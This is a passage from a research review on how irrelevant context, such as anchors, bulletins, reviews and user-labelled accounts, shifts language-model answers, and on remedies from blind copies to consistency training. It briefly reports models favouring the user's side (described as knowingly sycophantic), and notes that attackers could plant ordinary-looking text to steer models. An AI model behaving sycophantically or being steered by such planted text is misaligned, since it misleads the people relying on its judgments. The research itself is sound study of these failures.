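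For the choices that followed Reddit comments, adding "Please remain objective when answering this question" narrowed the gap between answers after opposing comments from 55.5 to 46.5 points on housing, from 39.9 to 32.1 on energy and from 27.8 to 23.7 on working arrangements. The reductions were 15% to 20% overall but varied a lot between models. On housing, the gap shrank by about 30% for Gemma but stayed at about 66 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

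### When a smaller shift is not an improvement

The 37% reduction is less impressive given the underlying rates. The table shows how often the models chose the less cautious action.

| | No bulletin | After failures | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reminder | 42.67% | 28.59% | −14.08 |
| With the reminder | 34.21% | 25.36% | −8.85 |
| Change | −8.46 | −3.23 | +5.23 |

The change in the shift is the change after the bulletin minus the change without it:

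−3.23 − (−8.46) = +5.23

The reminder made the models more cautious both with and without the bulletin. The shift shrank because the baseline rate fell further than the rate after the bulletin, even though the baseline prompts contained no external information to evaluate. In an extreme case, Qwen3-30B-A3B's shift shrank from 31 to 19 points almost entirely because its baseline fell from 48% to 35%. Its rate after the bulletin hardly changed (16.9% without the reminder and 16.4% with it).

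Zheng and colleagues use the term "baseline-induced pseudo-robustness" for the risk of mistaking a smaller shift for better use of information when a change in the baseline caused part of the reduction. They don't dispute that the shift shrank, but the workplace choices have no correct answers, so nobody can tell whether the extra caution was an improvement.

Comparing the two kinds of bulletin directly removes the need for a baseline. Without the reminder, the models took the less cautious action 35.6 percentage points more often after bulletins about successes than after bulletins about failures. With the reminder, the difference was 31.7 points, only 11% smaller. The objectivity result is more trustworthy in this respect because it already compares opposing comments with each other.

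The reminder seemed to work better next to the task, where it cut the shift after failures by about half, than in the system prompt, where it cut the shift by less than a quarter. However, it also changed the unexposed answers more when placed next to the task, lowering the baseline by 12.3 points instead of 4.6.

When a question has a correct answer, a remedy should improve the model's answers both with and without the prime. Suppose a model picks the wrong charger 9% of the time with no reviews and 28% of the time after reading praise for it. A remedy that raised the error rate without reviews to 25% and left the other at 28% would cut the shift from 19 points to 3, but the shopper would be worse off. Zheng and colleagues recommend judging remedies by accuracy both with and without the prime, though they did not test either reminder on the purchases. A remedy should also let the model change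 its answer when the new information is relevant, such as a correction to the charger's wattage.

### Telling a model to ignore a number

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether four prompts could reduce anchoring in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They used 12 questions from a forecasting game, each with a useful fact and another player's prediction. For example, a question about the temperature in Ottawa included last Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and a prediction of either 60°F or 76°F. The four prompts were instructions to reason step by step, to state general principles first, to ignore the prediction, or to reflect on the answer and correct it.

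None of these prompts worked. The anchoring index, calculated from average answers over the 12 questions, was about 0.78 for GPT-4o with the ordinary prompt and 0.88 with the instruction to ignore the prediction. For GPT-4, it was 0.88 and 0.89. With the other three prompts, GPT-4o's index was between 0.80 and 0.89.

Following another player's prediction can be reasonable, but not once the prompt says to ignore it. However, the original hint named only a player such as "Tom", while the new prompt called the source an expert. This may have made the number seem more credible and undermined the instruction.

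Lou and Sun had more success when they showed GPT-4 both predictions at once. On eight of the 12 questions, the two predictions were on either side of GPT-4's unanchored answer, and its new answer was very close to the unanchored one. On the other four, the new answer was still far from the unanchored one. For one of these, GPT-4 answered 234,700 without predictions, about 523,000 with one prediction, about 382,000 with the other, and about 454,000 with both. The answer with both is almost exactly halfway between the answers with one, so GPT-4 may have averaged the anchors. If so, a second anchor helps only when it is about as far from the right answer as the first, on the other side, and choosing such a number requires knowing roughly what the answer is.

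Newer models respond to instructions to ignore something, but not always by the right amount. In one experiment, Jhang told models how a situation had turned out and then asked them to estimate how likely that outcome was from the situation alone. Telling them to set the outcome aside lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates by 3.9 percentage points and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its higher reasoning setting, by 0.9. With the instruction, both models rated the outcome as less likely than they did in separate runs that never revealed it, though for Gemini the instruction had too small an effect to explain much of the difference.

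### Other prompts against anchoring

Huang and colleagues tried four remedies on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with their SynAnchors questions. They told the model to think carefully, added a background fact, asked the model to rethink its answer, or had it write up to 128 tokens on how it would judge the quantity without a reference value before giving a final answer. The table shows the share of questions on which each model counted as anchored.

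| Remedy | Llama, two-step | Llama, stray number | Qwen, two-step | Qwen, stray number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Think carefully | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Background fact | 43.3% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Rethink the answer | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Write own criteria first | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

Writing criteria first was the only method that reduced anchoring on the two-step questions for both models, and it halved the rate for Llama. A vague request to rethink made Qwen's anchoring worse, perhaps because it gave the model nothing new to reason about. The background facts may have failed because they could contain numbers of their own. For a question about plastic waste in the UK, for example, the added fact was that the country has about 27.8 million households.

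All four remedies raised the rates at which answers changed after a stray number. Those rates include changes away from the number, so the increases don't necessarily mean that answers shifted more strongly toward it. They do show that the remedies failed to make the answers more stable.

Kraishan tested a different instruction, telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The average anchoring score fell by 0.015, from about 0.16, so most of the effect remained. The score fell on all five anchoring vignettes and in five of the seven models, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Kraishan added the instruction only to the prompts with an anchor and compared the answers with those from the original control prompts. Restating the numbers might have changed the answers without an anchor too, but Kraishan did not test the control prompts with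 the instruction added.

### Asking for several estimates

Instead of telling the model how to treat the anchor, Jhang changed the form of the answer. The model had to give five estimates in one reply, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right, and software calculated the weighted average. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the chance that a man who loves watching birds is both a long-distance truck driver and a member of a birdwatching club. Its direct answer was 2%. Its five estimates gave almost the same result:

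0.15 × 0.5% + 0.30 × 1% + 0.30 × 2% + 0.15 × 3% + 0.10 × 5% = 1.925%

With random anchors, the effect of this format depended on the model. Qwen3-8B's anchoring index fell from 0.946 to 0.338, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.039 to 0.197. On Jhang's logarithmic scale, this means Qwen3-8B's typical estimate after the high anchor was about 1.3 times its estimate after the low one, instead of 2.15 times. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference grew from about 3% to 17%.

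This may be because a model that would otherwise copy the anchor has to generate other values, while a model that already has a good answer has to add worse ones, and the anchor is an obvious candidate. Jhang did not test this explanation, and these index figures are descriptive averages without a formal test. But they are a good reason not to choose a remedy based on results from a single model.

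The format also affected how well models used relevant information. In another condition, Jhang told the models that an outcome had occurred and asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's average error by 10.7 percentage points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2 points. The increase for gpt-oss-120b was the largest effect in Jhang's 45 preregistered tests.

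A follow-up with four models, including Qwen3-8B, separated asking for weights from using them in the average. It used two kinds of calculation with a correct answer: updating a probability from new evidence, and combining the rates of two groups, which the prompt gave as either successes or failures. The table shows average errors in percentage points, with the gap between the two descriptions in the last column.

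| What the prompt asked for | Error, updating | Error, combining groups | Gap between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Worked arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights increased both errors and the gap. Replacing the weighted average of the same estimates with a plain average changed the results by less than 0.1 points, so the request caused the harm, not the averaging. Asking for worked arithmetic gave the best results on every measure and eliminated the effect of the description.

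### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning most clearly cancelled an effect of wording on the arithmetic questions, but those questions contained all the information needed to calculate the answer. The evidence that reasoning helps is weaker for estimates and open choices.

The two reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested were the least anchored, but they also differ from the others in size and training, so reasoning may not be the cause. Still, the anchor tended to appear less in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on questions where the anchoring was mild. Other considerations in the reasoning may have weakened the anchor's effect, or the model may have relied less on the anchor when it could already estimate the answer.

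Kraishan made a closer comparison by running Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning both on and off. DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3 can't turn it off, so Kraishan compared them with related models that answer directly. Each reasoning model ran with limits of up to 8,192 reasoning tokens. Kraishan also recorded how many tokens the models actually used, which often had little to do with the limit:

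| Model | Limit of 0 | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |

GPT-5.1's highest reasoning limit was eight times its lowest positive one, but the model did not reason eight times as much. Using the recorded tokens, Kraishan found no reliable decline in bias as reasoning increased for any model. On a scale from 0 to 1, bias scores averaged 0.031 higher for the reasoning models than for their counterparts (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). These scores measure the size of each shift regardless of direction, so the doubts about the signs of Kraishan's other results don't affect them.

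The study still can't rule out that longer reasoning usefully reduces bias. It tested only modest amounts of reasoning, with only five vignettes for each bias. The average also includes the loss-aversion vignettes, where the gamble can be the better choice, so better reasoning could look like more bias. The anchoring vignettes don't have this problem, but anchoring didn't reliably decline either.

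Reasoning made the shifts larger on the workplace choices. Zheng and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B answering directly with the same model reasoning for up to 8,192 tokens first. This table shows how often the model chose the less cautious action.

| | No bulletin | After failures | After successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 39.4% | 15.0% | 70.6% |
| With reasoning | 33.3% | 3.1% | 88.1% |

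The shift after successes grew from 31 to 55 points. The shift after failures grew from 24 to 30 points, which could be due to chance. Pseudo-robustness cannot explain the result, because the gap between the rates after the two kinds of bulletin widened from 56 to 85 points. But the result comes from one model and one form of the prompt.

The researchers also read 48 of the model's reasoning texts, and all of them used the bulletin to support the recommended action. In 25 of them, the model first acknowledged a limit of the evidence. In one text about whether to have a document proofread again, it wrote that the bulletin suggested a correlation and not a strict rule, then cited it as a reason to publish after one check. In another, it invented a connection, writing that the arts centre belonged to the same system as the organisations in the bulletin. These texts were not a random sample,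 and written reasoning doesn't always reveal what caused an answer. But they suggest that reasoning could increase a shift because a model that has to justify a choice between two defensible actions may use whatever material is available.

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between a standard and a premium product. They described the purchase in different ways, for example as a small treat or as an ordinary purchase. All 12 models chose the premium product more often after descriptions that emphasised enjoyment, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which ran with reasoning on. The Qwen3 models were tested with and without reasoning, and reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect and sometimes increased it. However, a shopper who wants a treat may well prefer better quality, so some of this shift is appropriate, and reasoning should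 not remove that part.

The results conflict less when grouped by task. Worked arithmetic helps because it leads the model to the facts that determine the answer. A workplace choice has no such calculation, so longer reasoning gives the model more opportunity to use the bulletin. The charger purchases would test this explanation well because they combine irrelevant reviews with a rule the model can check step by step, but Zheng and colleagues tested them only with immediate answers.

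Longer reasoning can accompany worse results even on questions with correct answers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic as they reasoned for longer, but that longer reasoning lowered accuracy on some tasks created for the study. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Without distractors, answers with longer reasoning were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on two others. With misleading distractors in the context, they were less accurate on all four. The distractors may have caused both the errors and the extra length, so this result does not prove that stopping earlier would have helped.

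The context can also change how much a model reasons. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), adding a long input cut Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on mathematics problems from about 8,000 tokens to 3,800. With reasoning off, its replies became only 19% shorter. So a user who turns on reasoning to counter a long, irrelevant context may get much less reasoning than if they had asked the question on its own.

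## Does removing the material or retraining the model work better?

Removing the material works better when someone can identify what to remove, because text that isn't in the context can't affect the answer. Retraining weakens the effect of the cues used in training, but it works less well on other cues and can also make a model ignore correct hints. Researchers have mostly tested the two approaches on different tasks, so the comparison is indirect.

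Telling a model to ignore a passage leaves the passage in the context. The model then has to produce the answer it would have given without the passage, and it may have no way to work that out. Deleting the passage avoids this problem because the model only has to answer the question.

### Asking a copy that doesn't know

Christian and Mazor (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 to make 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. "Yes" was always the favourable answer. Each decision had eight versions that varied the person's gender and race, and a blind version that mentioned neither and called the person "they".

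For each version, the researchers subtracted the logit of "no" from the logit of "yes" and measured how far the result was from the blind version's. The table shows the average distance.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
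| A question about what it would decide if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The full version, followed by the blind version | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 changes the odds of "yes" by a factor of about 4, and a distance of 9.24 changes them by a factor of about 10,000. Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The first three instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people. Judged by group averages alone, this would have looked like progress. Part of the extra distance may come from the wording of the instructions, because several of them made "yes" more likely regardless of the person.

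In the last row, the conversation contained the full version followed by the blind one, and the user asked the model to consider only the blind one. Differences between groups were no longer statistically significant, but the answers were still far from those the model gave when it saw only the blind version. Adding a blind version doesn't reliably help if the full one stays in the context.

The researchers then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 used it 24% of the time. When asked what they would decide if they didn't know the person's race and gender, Qwen used it 8% of the time and GPT-4.1 35%. A pronoun gave away the person's gender in 18% to 33% of GPT-4.1's prompts and 65% to 78% of Qwen's. Some prompts left out the question, as if the copy could see the earlier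 conversation.

The method worked much better when the researchers wrote the blind prompt themselves and gave the model the copy's answer. Both models usually adopted that answer. Their responses were closer to the blind ones than when they had no special instruction, and neither model significantly favoured any group. So the models can use a blind answer well, but they seldom obtained one without help.

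The final model still had access to the person's race and gender and could override the copy. This matters because instructions against favouring the user did not eliminate bias in a second experiment. The researchers wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over washing up, and put both people's accounts in every prompt, changing only their order and which was labelled "my side" or "their side". Labelling an account as the user's raised the model's preference for it by 16.1 logits in Qwen and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. With the instructions, Qwen's bias was still above 11. GPT-4.1's fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 with two of them, but "Do not be sycophantic" produced a bias of 5.9 against the user.

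The blind copies received labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". Qwen followed its copy's verdict 85% of the time and GPT-4.1 79%, which greatly reduced the bias without eliminating it. GPT-4.1 followed the copy more often when the verdict favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. However, the final model still had the label "my side" in its context, which may have influenced its answer as before, so the result doesn't establish intent. A developer can avoid the problem by using the copy's answer directly.

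Both experiments concern details within the question. An unrelated earlier passage should be easier to remove, since software can drop a whole message without rewriting any pronouns, but it is hard to decide which messages are unrelated.

### Rewriting the context first

One option is to let the model decide. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, proposed a method with two steps:

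1. The model reads the whole context and writes a new version that keeps only the useful parts.
2. The model answers from the new version, without seeing the original.

They tested it with Llama 2 70B Chat on 200 trivia questions. In most of the prompts, the user tentatively suggested a right or wrong answer or tentatively rejected the right one.

| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original, with the opinion | 62.8% |
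| Original, with a request for an unbiased answer | 71.7% |
| Rewritten version added to the original | 74.5% |
| Rewritten version only | 80.3% |
| Question with no opinion | 82.0% |

Rewriting recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, but much of that gain disappeared when the original stayed in the context. Christian and Mazor's later result with the blind version fits this pattern.

The method also helped with arithmetic problems that Shi and colleagues (2023) had made harder by adding an irrelevant sentence. One problem about how many sweets Mary has, for example, includes the fact that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem, and by about 12 points when it was random. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences didn't help consistently.

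The model that rewrites the context has to read the irrelevant material, so that material can influence what it keeps. With the charger reviews, it might keep the praise for the 60-watt charger as useful product information, or leave out the 65-watt requirement. If it leaves out the requirement, the model that answers can't recover it, because that model never sees the original. Weston and Sukhbaatar also noticed that weaker models sometimes made copying mistakes, such as cutting off the end of a long poem, but did not measure how often. Removing opinions also removed correct suggestions, which had raised accuracy above its level with no opinion.

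Later tests show that rewriting a prompt once can make answers worse. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, added misleading cues to questions from finance, healthcare and law. One cue stated that most people favoured a certain answer, which was always wrong. They compared a single rewrite with a repeated procedure in which the model checks each sentence for bias, names the kind of bias, rewrites the prompt and checks it again. The table shows accuracy on the finance questions, averaged over prompts with one cue and prompts with several.

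| Model | No rewriting | One rewrite | Repeated rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 49.4% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

For GPT-3.5, a single rewrite cut accuracy from 46.8% to 36.8% when the cue was the majority's opinion. Repeated rewriting raised it to 86.0%.

These gains are large, but the cues were easy to recognise. A sentence saying most people think the answer is B is clearly meant to influence the answer, while the insurer's summary in the greeting-card task looks like ordinary information. The cues also always pointed to the wrong answer, so the finance results can't show whether rewriting preserves evidence that should change an answer.

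### Putting the passage in a tool response

Many assistants keep the user's messages separate from what they find with tools such as web search. A model might give less weight to a passage marked as a tool's output, so Zheng and colleagues repeated their test of 24 workplace choices with the bulletins in a tool response. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of the less cautious action, compared with no bulletin.

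| Model | Failures, user message | Failures, tool response | Successes, user message | Successes, tool response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | −18.5 | −22.0 | +18.5 | +15.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | −24.4 | +13.9 | +28.5 | +12.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | −23.0 | −14.7 | +29.7 | +11.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −41.8 | −9.7 | +9.5 | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −37.0 | −8.0 | +19.3 | +8.4 |

Four of the five models still became more cautious after failures and less cautious after successes. The fifth, Mistral, became less cautious after both. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the tool boundary doesn't reliably remove the influence.

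The shifts shrank considerably, though. The average gap between the two kinds of bulletin fell from 50 points to about 19. It stayed at 37 points for Gemma and practically disappeared for Mistral. Mistral's probability rose by about 13 points whichever bulletin it received, so the reversal after failures probably comes from the tool format rather than the bulletin's content. A neutral tool response would test this.

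Besides the label, the comparison changed the passage's position and added a tool call that the researchers had written in advance. They used only one answer format, so the size of the reduction may differ with other formats.

### Why ranking instructions doesn't solve the problem

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, as Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. A model trained this way should follow its developer's instructions over a user's, and a user's over any command in a retrieved web page. This helps against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in text that the model will read.

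The insurer's summary contains no command. A model can follow every instruction it has, answer the right question in the right format, and still choose the more cautious option because of the summary. Zheng and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by publishing ordinary text that a model is likely to retrieve, because the text would contain no instruction for the model to reject.

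Training a model to give all tool output less weight wouldn't solve the problem either. A web search might return both praise for a charger's packaging and a correction to its wattage, and the shopper needs the model to use the correction.

### Gathering facts in one call and deciding in another

Zheng and colleagues instead suggest separating the search for information from the decision. In one call, the model would read the sources, extract the facts relevant to the user's criteria, and note where each came from. In a second call, with a fresh context, it would receive only the criteria and the facts with their source notes. For the chargers, the model would then get the requirements, prices and specifications but no reviews.

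They have not tested this design, and its first step has the same weakness as rewriting. Suppose it removes every irrelevant review but loses a deciding fact 10% of the time, leaving the model to guess between the two products. With the charger task's error rate of about 9% without reviews, the new error rate would be

0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 50% = 13.1%

That is much better than the 28% after praise for the wrong product, but worse than the 9% when there was nothing to remove. The benefit therefore depends on how often irrelevant material appears in ordinary use.

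A fair test should measure accuracy with and without the reviews, and how the model responds to a real correction. It should also record which facts the first call drops, distorts or wrongly keeps, to show where the errors arise. The comparison should include a single call that uses about as much computation as the two calls together, since two calls give the model more chance to work out the answer.

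The workplace choices would be a harder test because they have no stated criteria. In the first call, the model would have to judge whether failures at other firms are relevant, which is what seems to go wrong in a single call.

### Training on cues and irrelevant text

Training could avoid the extra calls. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggested training a model to answer from the original context as it would from the rewritten one, but did not try it. In a 2024 paper, Yoran and colleagues trained models on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant retrieved passages. The mixture matters because a model trained only with irrelevant passages could learn to ignore every passage.

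Most recent work uses consistency training, which rewards a model for responding the same way to different versions of a prompt. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a general formula, which for a single cue becomes

loss = average of d(f(question with cue), f(question without cue))

Here f is the part of the model's behaviour that should stay the same, such as its answer or its internal activations, and d measures the difference. The loss is lowest when the cue has no effect. It doesn't depend on whether the cue was right.

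*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that training on either answers or activations made Gemini 2.5 Flash less easily swayed by irrelevant cues. The training uses the model's own responses, so it doesn't need a fixed set of ideal answers that can go out of date. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds two methods that target other internal values, including attention weights, and applies them to more kinds of prompts, such as long conversations with a frustrated user.

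In the most careful comparison, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four methods:

- **BCT** trains the model to repeat its uncued answer when the cue is present.
- **ACT** keeps its internal activations close to those without the cue.
- **AttCT** does the same for its attention weights.
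- **RMCT** uses rewards to keep the cued answer about as frequent as it is without the cue.

The training cue was a suggested answer, such as "I believe the answer is B", placed before 1,213 multiple-choice questions. All four methods reduced its influence. On Gemma, BCT and RMCT prevented at least three quarters of the errors caused by wrong suggestions, and the other two methods prevented about half. On Llama, RMCT prevented nearly all of these errors.

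The benefit was smaller for five kinds of cue that the models had not seen in training, including a distracting fact and an earlier answer planted in the conversation. RMCT transferred best to these cues, while BCT made almost no difference on Llama. After RMCT, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions with no cue. This new bias explains part of RMCT's advantage on Gemma, because it makes the model less likely to follow cues to other answers without improving how it uses information.

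In training, every cue came before the question, and the methods worked much less well on cues that came after the answer options. At the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the influence of wrong cues. Training BCT with cues in four positions made it work at the end too, but on Llama this halved its effect on cues at the beginning.

### Does training make models ignore useful context?

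The trained models also followed correct suggestions less. In one test, Gupta and colleagues used questions that the models got wrong on their own and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Training reduced the influence of both kinds of suggestion by about the same amount. Basing BCT's training answers on whether the cue was correct did not fix this, because BCT's effects on wrong and correct cues mostly weakened together.

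How much this matters depends on the cue. A random number should have no influence even if it happens to be right, so the loss would be an improvement by the standard of context invariance. A user's belief is different because it may be based on knowledge that the model lacks. The comparison doesn't show whether the models would also ignore real evidence, such as the corrected wattage. To teach models to distinguish evidence from irrelevant cues, the training data would need pairs of prompts where the answer should stay the same and pairs where it should change.

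There is some evidence that rewarding correct answers works better than rewarding unchanged ones. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wang and others in which half the cues were right and training rewarded the correct answer. The trained models kept their performance when the cue was right.

Accuracy without cues fell by at most 5 percentage points on the main test. Consistency training can have other drawbacks, because it uses the model's existing behaviour as the standard. According to Gupta and colleagues, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* found that it made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

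### Changing the model's internal activity

Switching off the attention heads that promote repetition is more direct, but Niu and colleagues found a separate set of heads for each type of fact. Using separate sets would be impractical for an assistant that answers all kinds of questions, so a set that works across types would be more useful.

In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, switching off a shared set of 40 heads in Llama 3.1 8B restored 72% of the lead that the right answer had lost to the distracting one. The larger set of 80 restored about twice as much. Heads chosen for one type of fact worked best on that type, less well on related types and worst on unrelated ones. The shared set also did less damage to ordinary factual completions than the specialised sets tested.

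Liu and Chu searched for attention heads that make a model repeat whole sentences. To limit damage to the model's other abilities, they penalized changes to its predictions when there was no context. They kept the heads selected for at least half of 16 types of fact. They report that switching off 2% to 4% of all heads reduced repetition without hurting performance.

These methods target only repetition, so they may do little about shifts that have other causes. They also require access to the model's internals, which users of closed models don't have.

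Activation steering adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations to encourage or suppress a behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three open-weight models and found that steering one often changed many others. Steering a model to be less responsive to irrelevant text could therefore have unwanted effects, so a test of this approach should measure other behaviours too.

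### How the remedies compare

None of these remedies has good evidence that it meets all three requirements: reducing the influence of unfamiliar irrelevant text, keeping the model's use of relevant text, and doing so at an acceptable cost. The table also includes the separate calls for gathering and deciding, which are still only a proposal.

| Remedy | What it removes | Main costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
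| Ask a blind copy | All the deleted information, if the copy's answer is final | An extra call, and someone must choose what to delete | Two models; strong results with prompts that researchers had redacted |
| Rewrite the context | Whatever the model judges irrelevant or biased | At least one extra call; can lose useful facts | Several older models, mostly with obvious cues |
| Use a tool response | Nothing | Little extra computation | Five open-weight models and one answer format; smaller shifts in most models |
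| Gather, then decide | Everything except the extracted facts | At least two calls; can lose or distort facts | Untested |
| Consistency training | Nothing from the context, but it weakens the trained cues | Training; correct hints lose influence too | Four methods compared on two small models; weaker on new cues |
| Switch off attention heads | Part of the tendency to repeat earlier text | Access to the model; possible harm to other abilities | Open-weight models on short questions, mostly about facts |
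| Steer activations | Nothing from the context | Access to the model; changes in other behaviours | Side effects measured in three models, but not the effect on priming |
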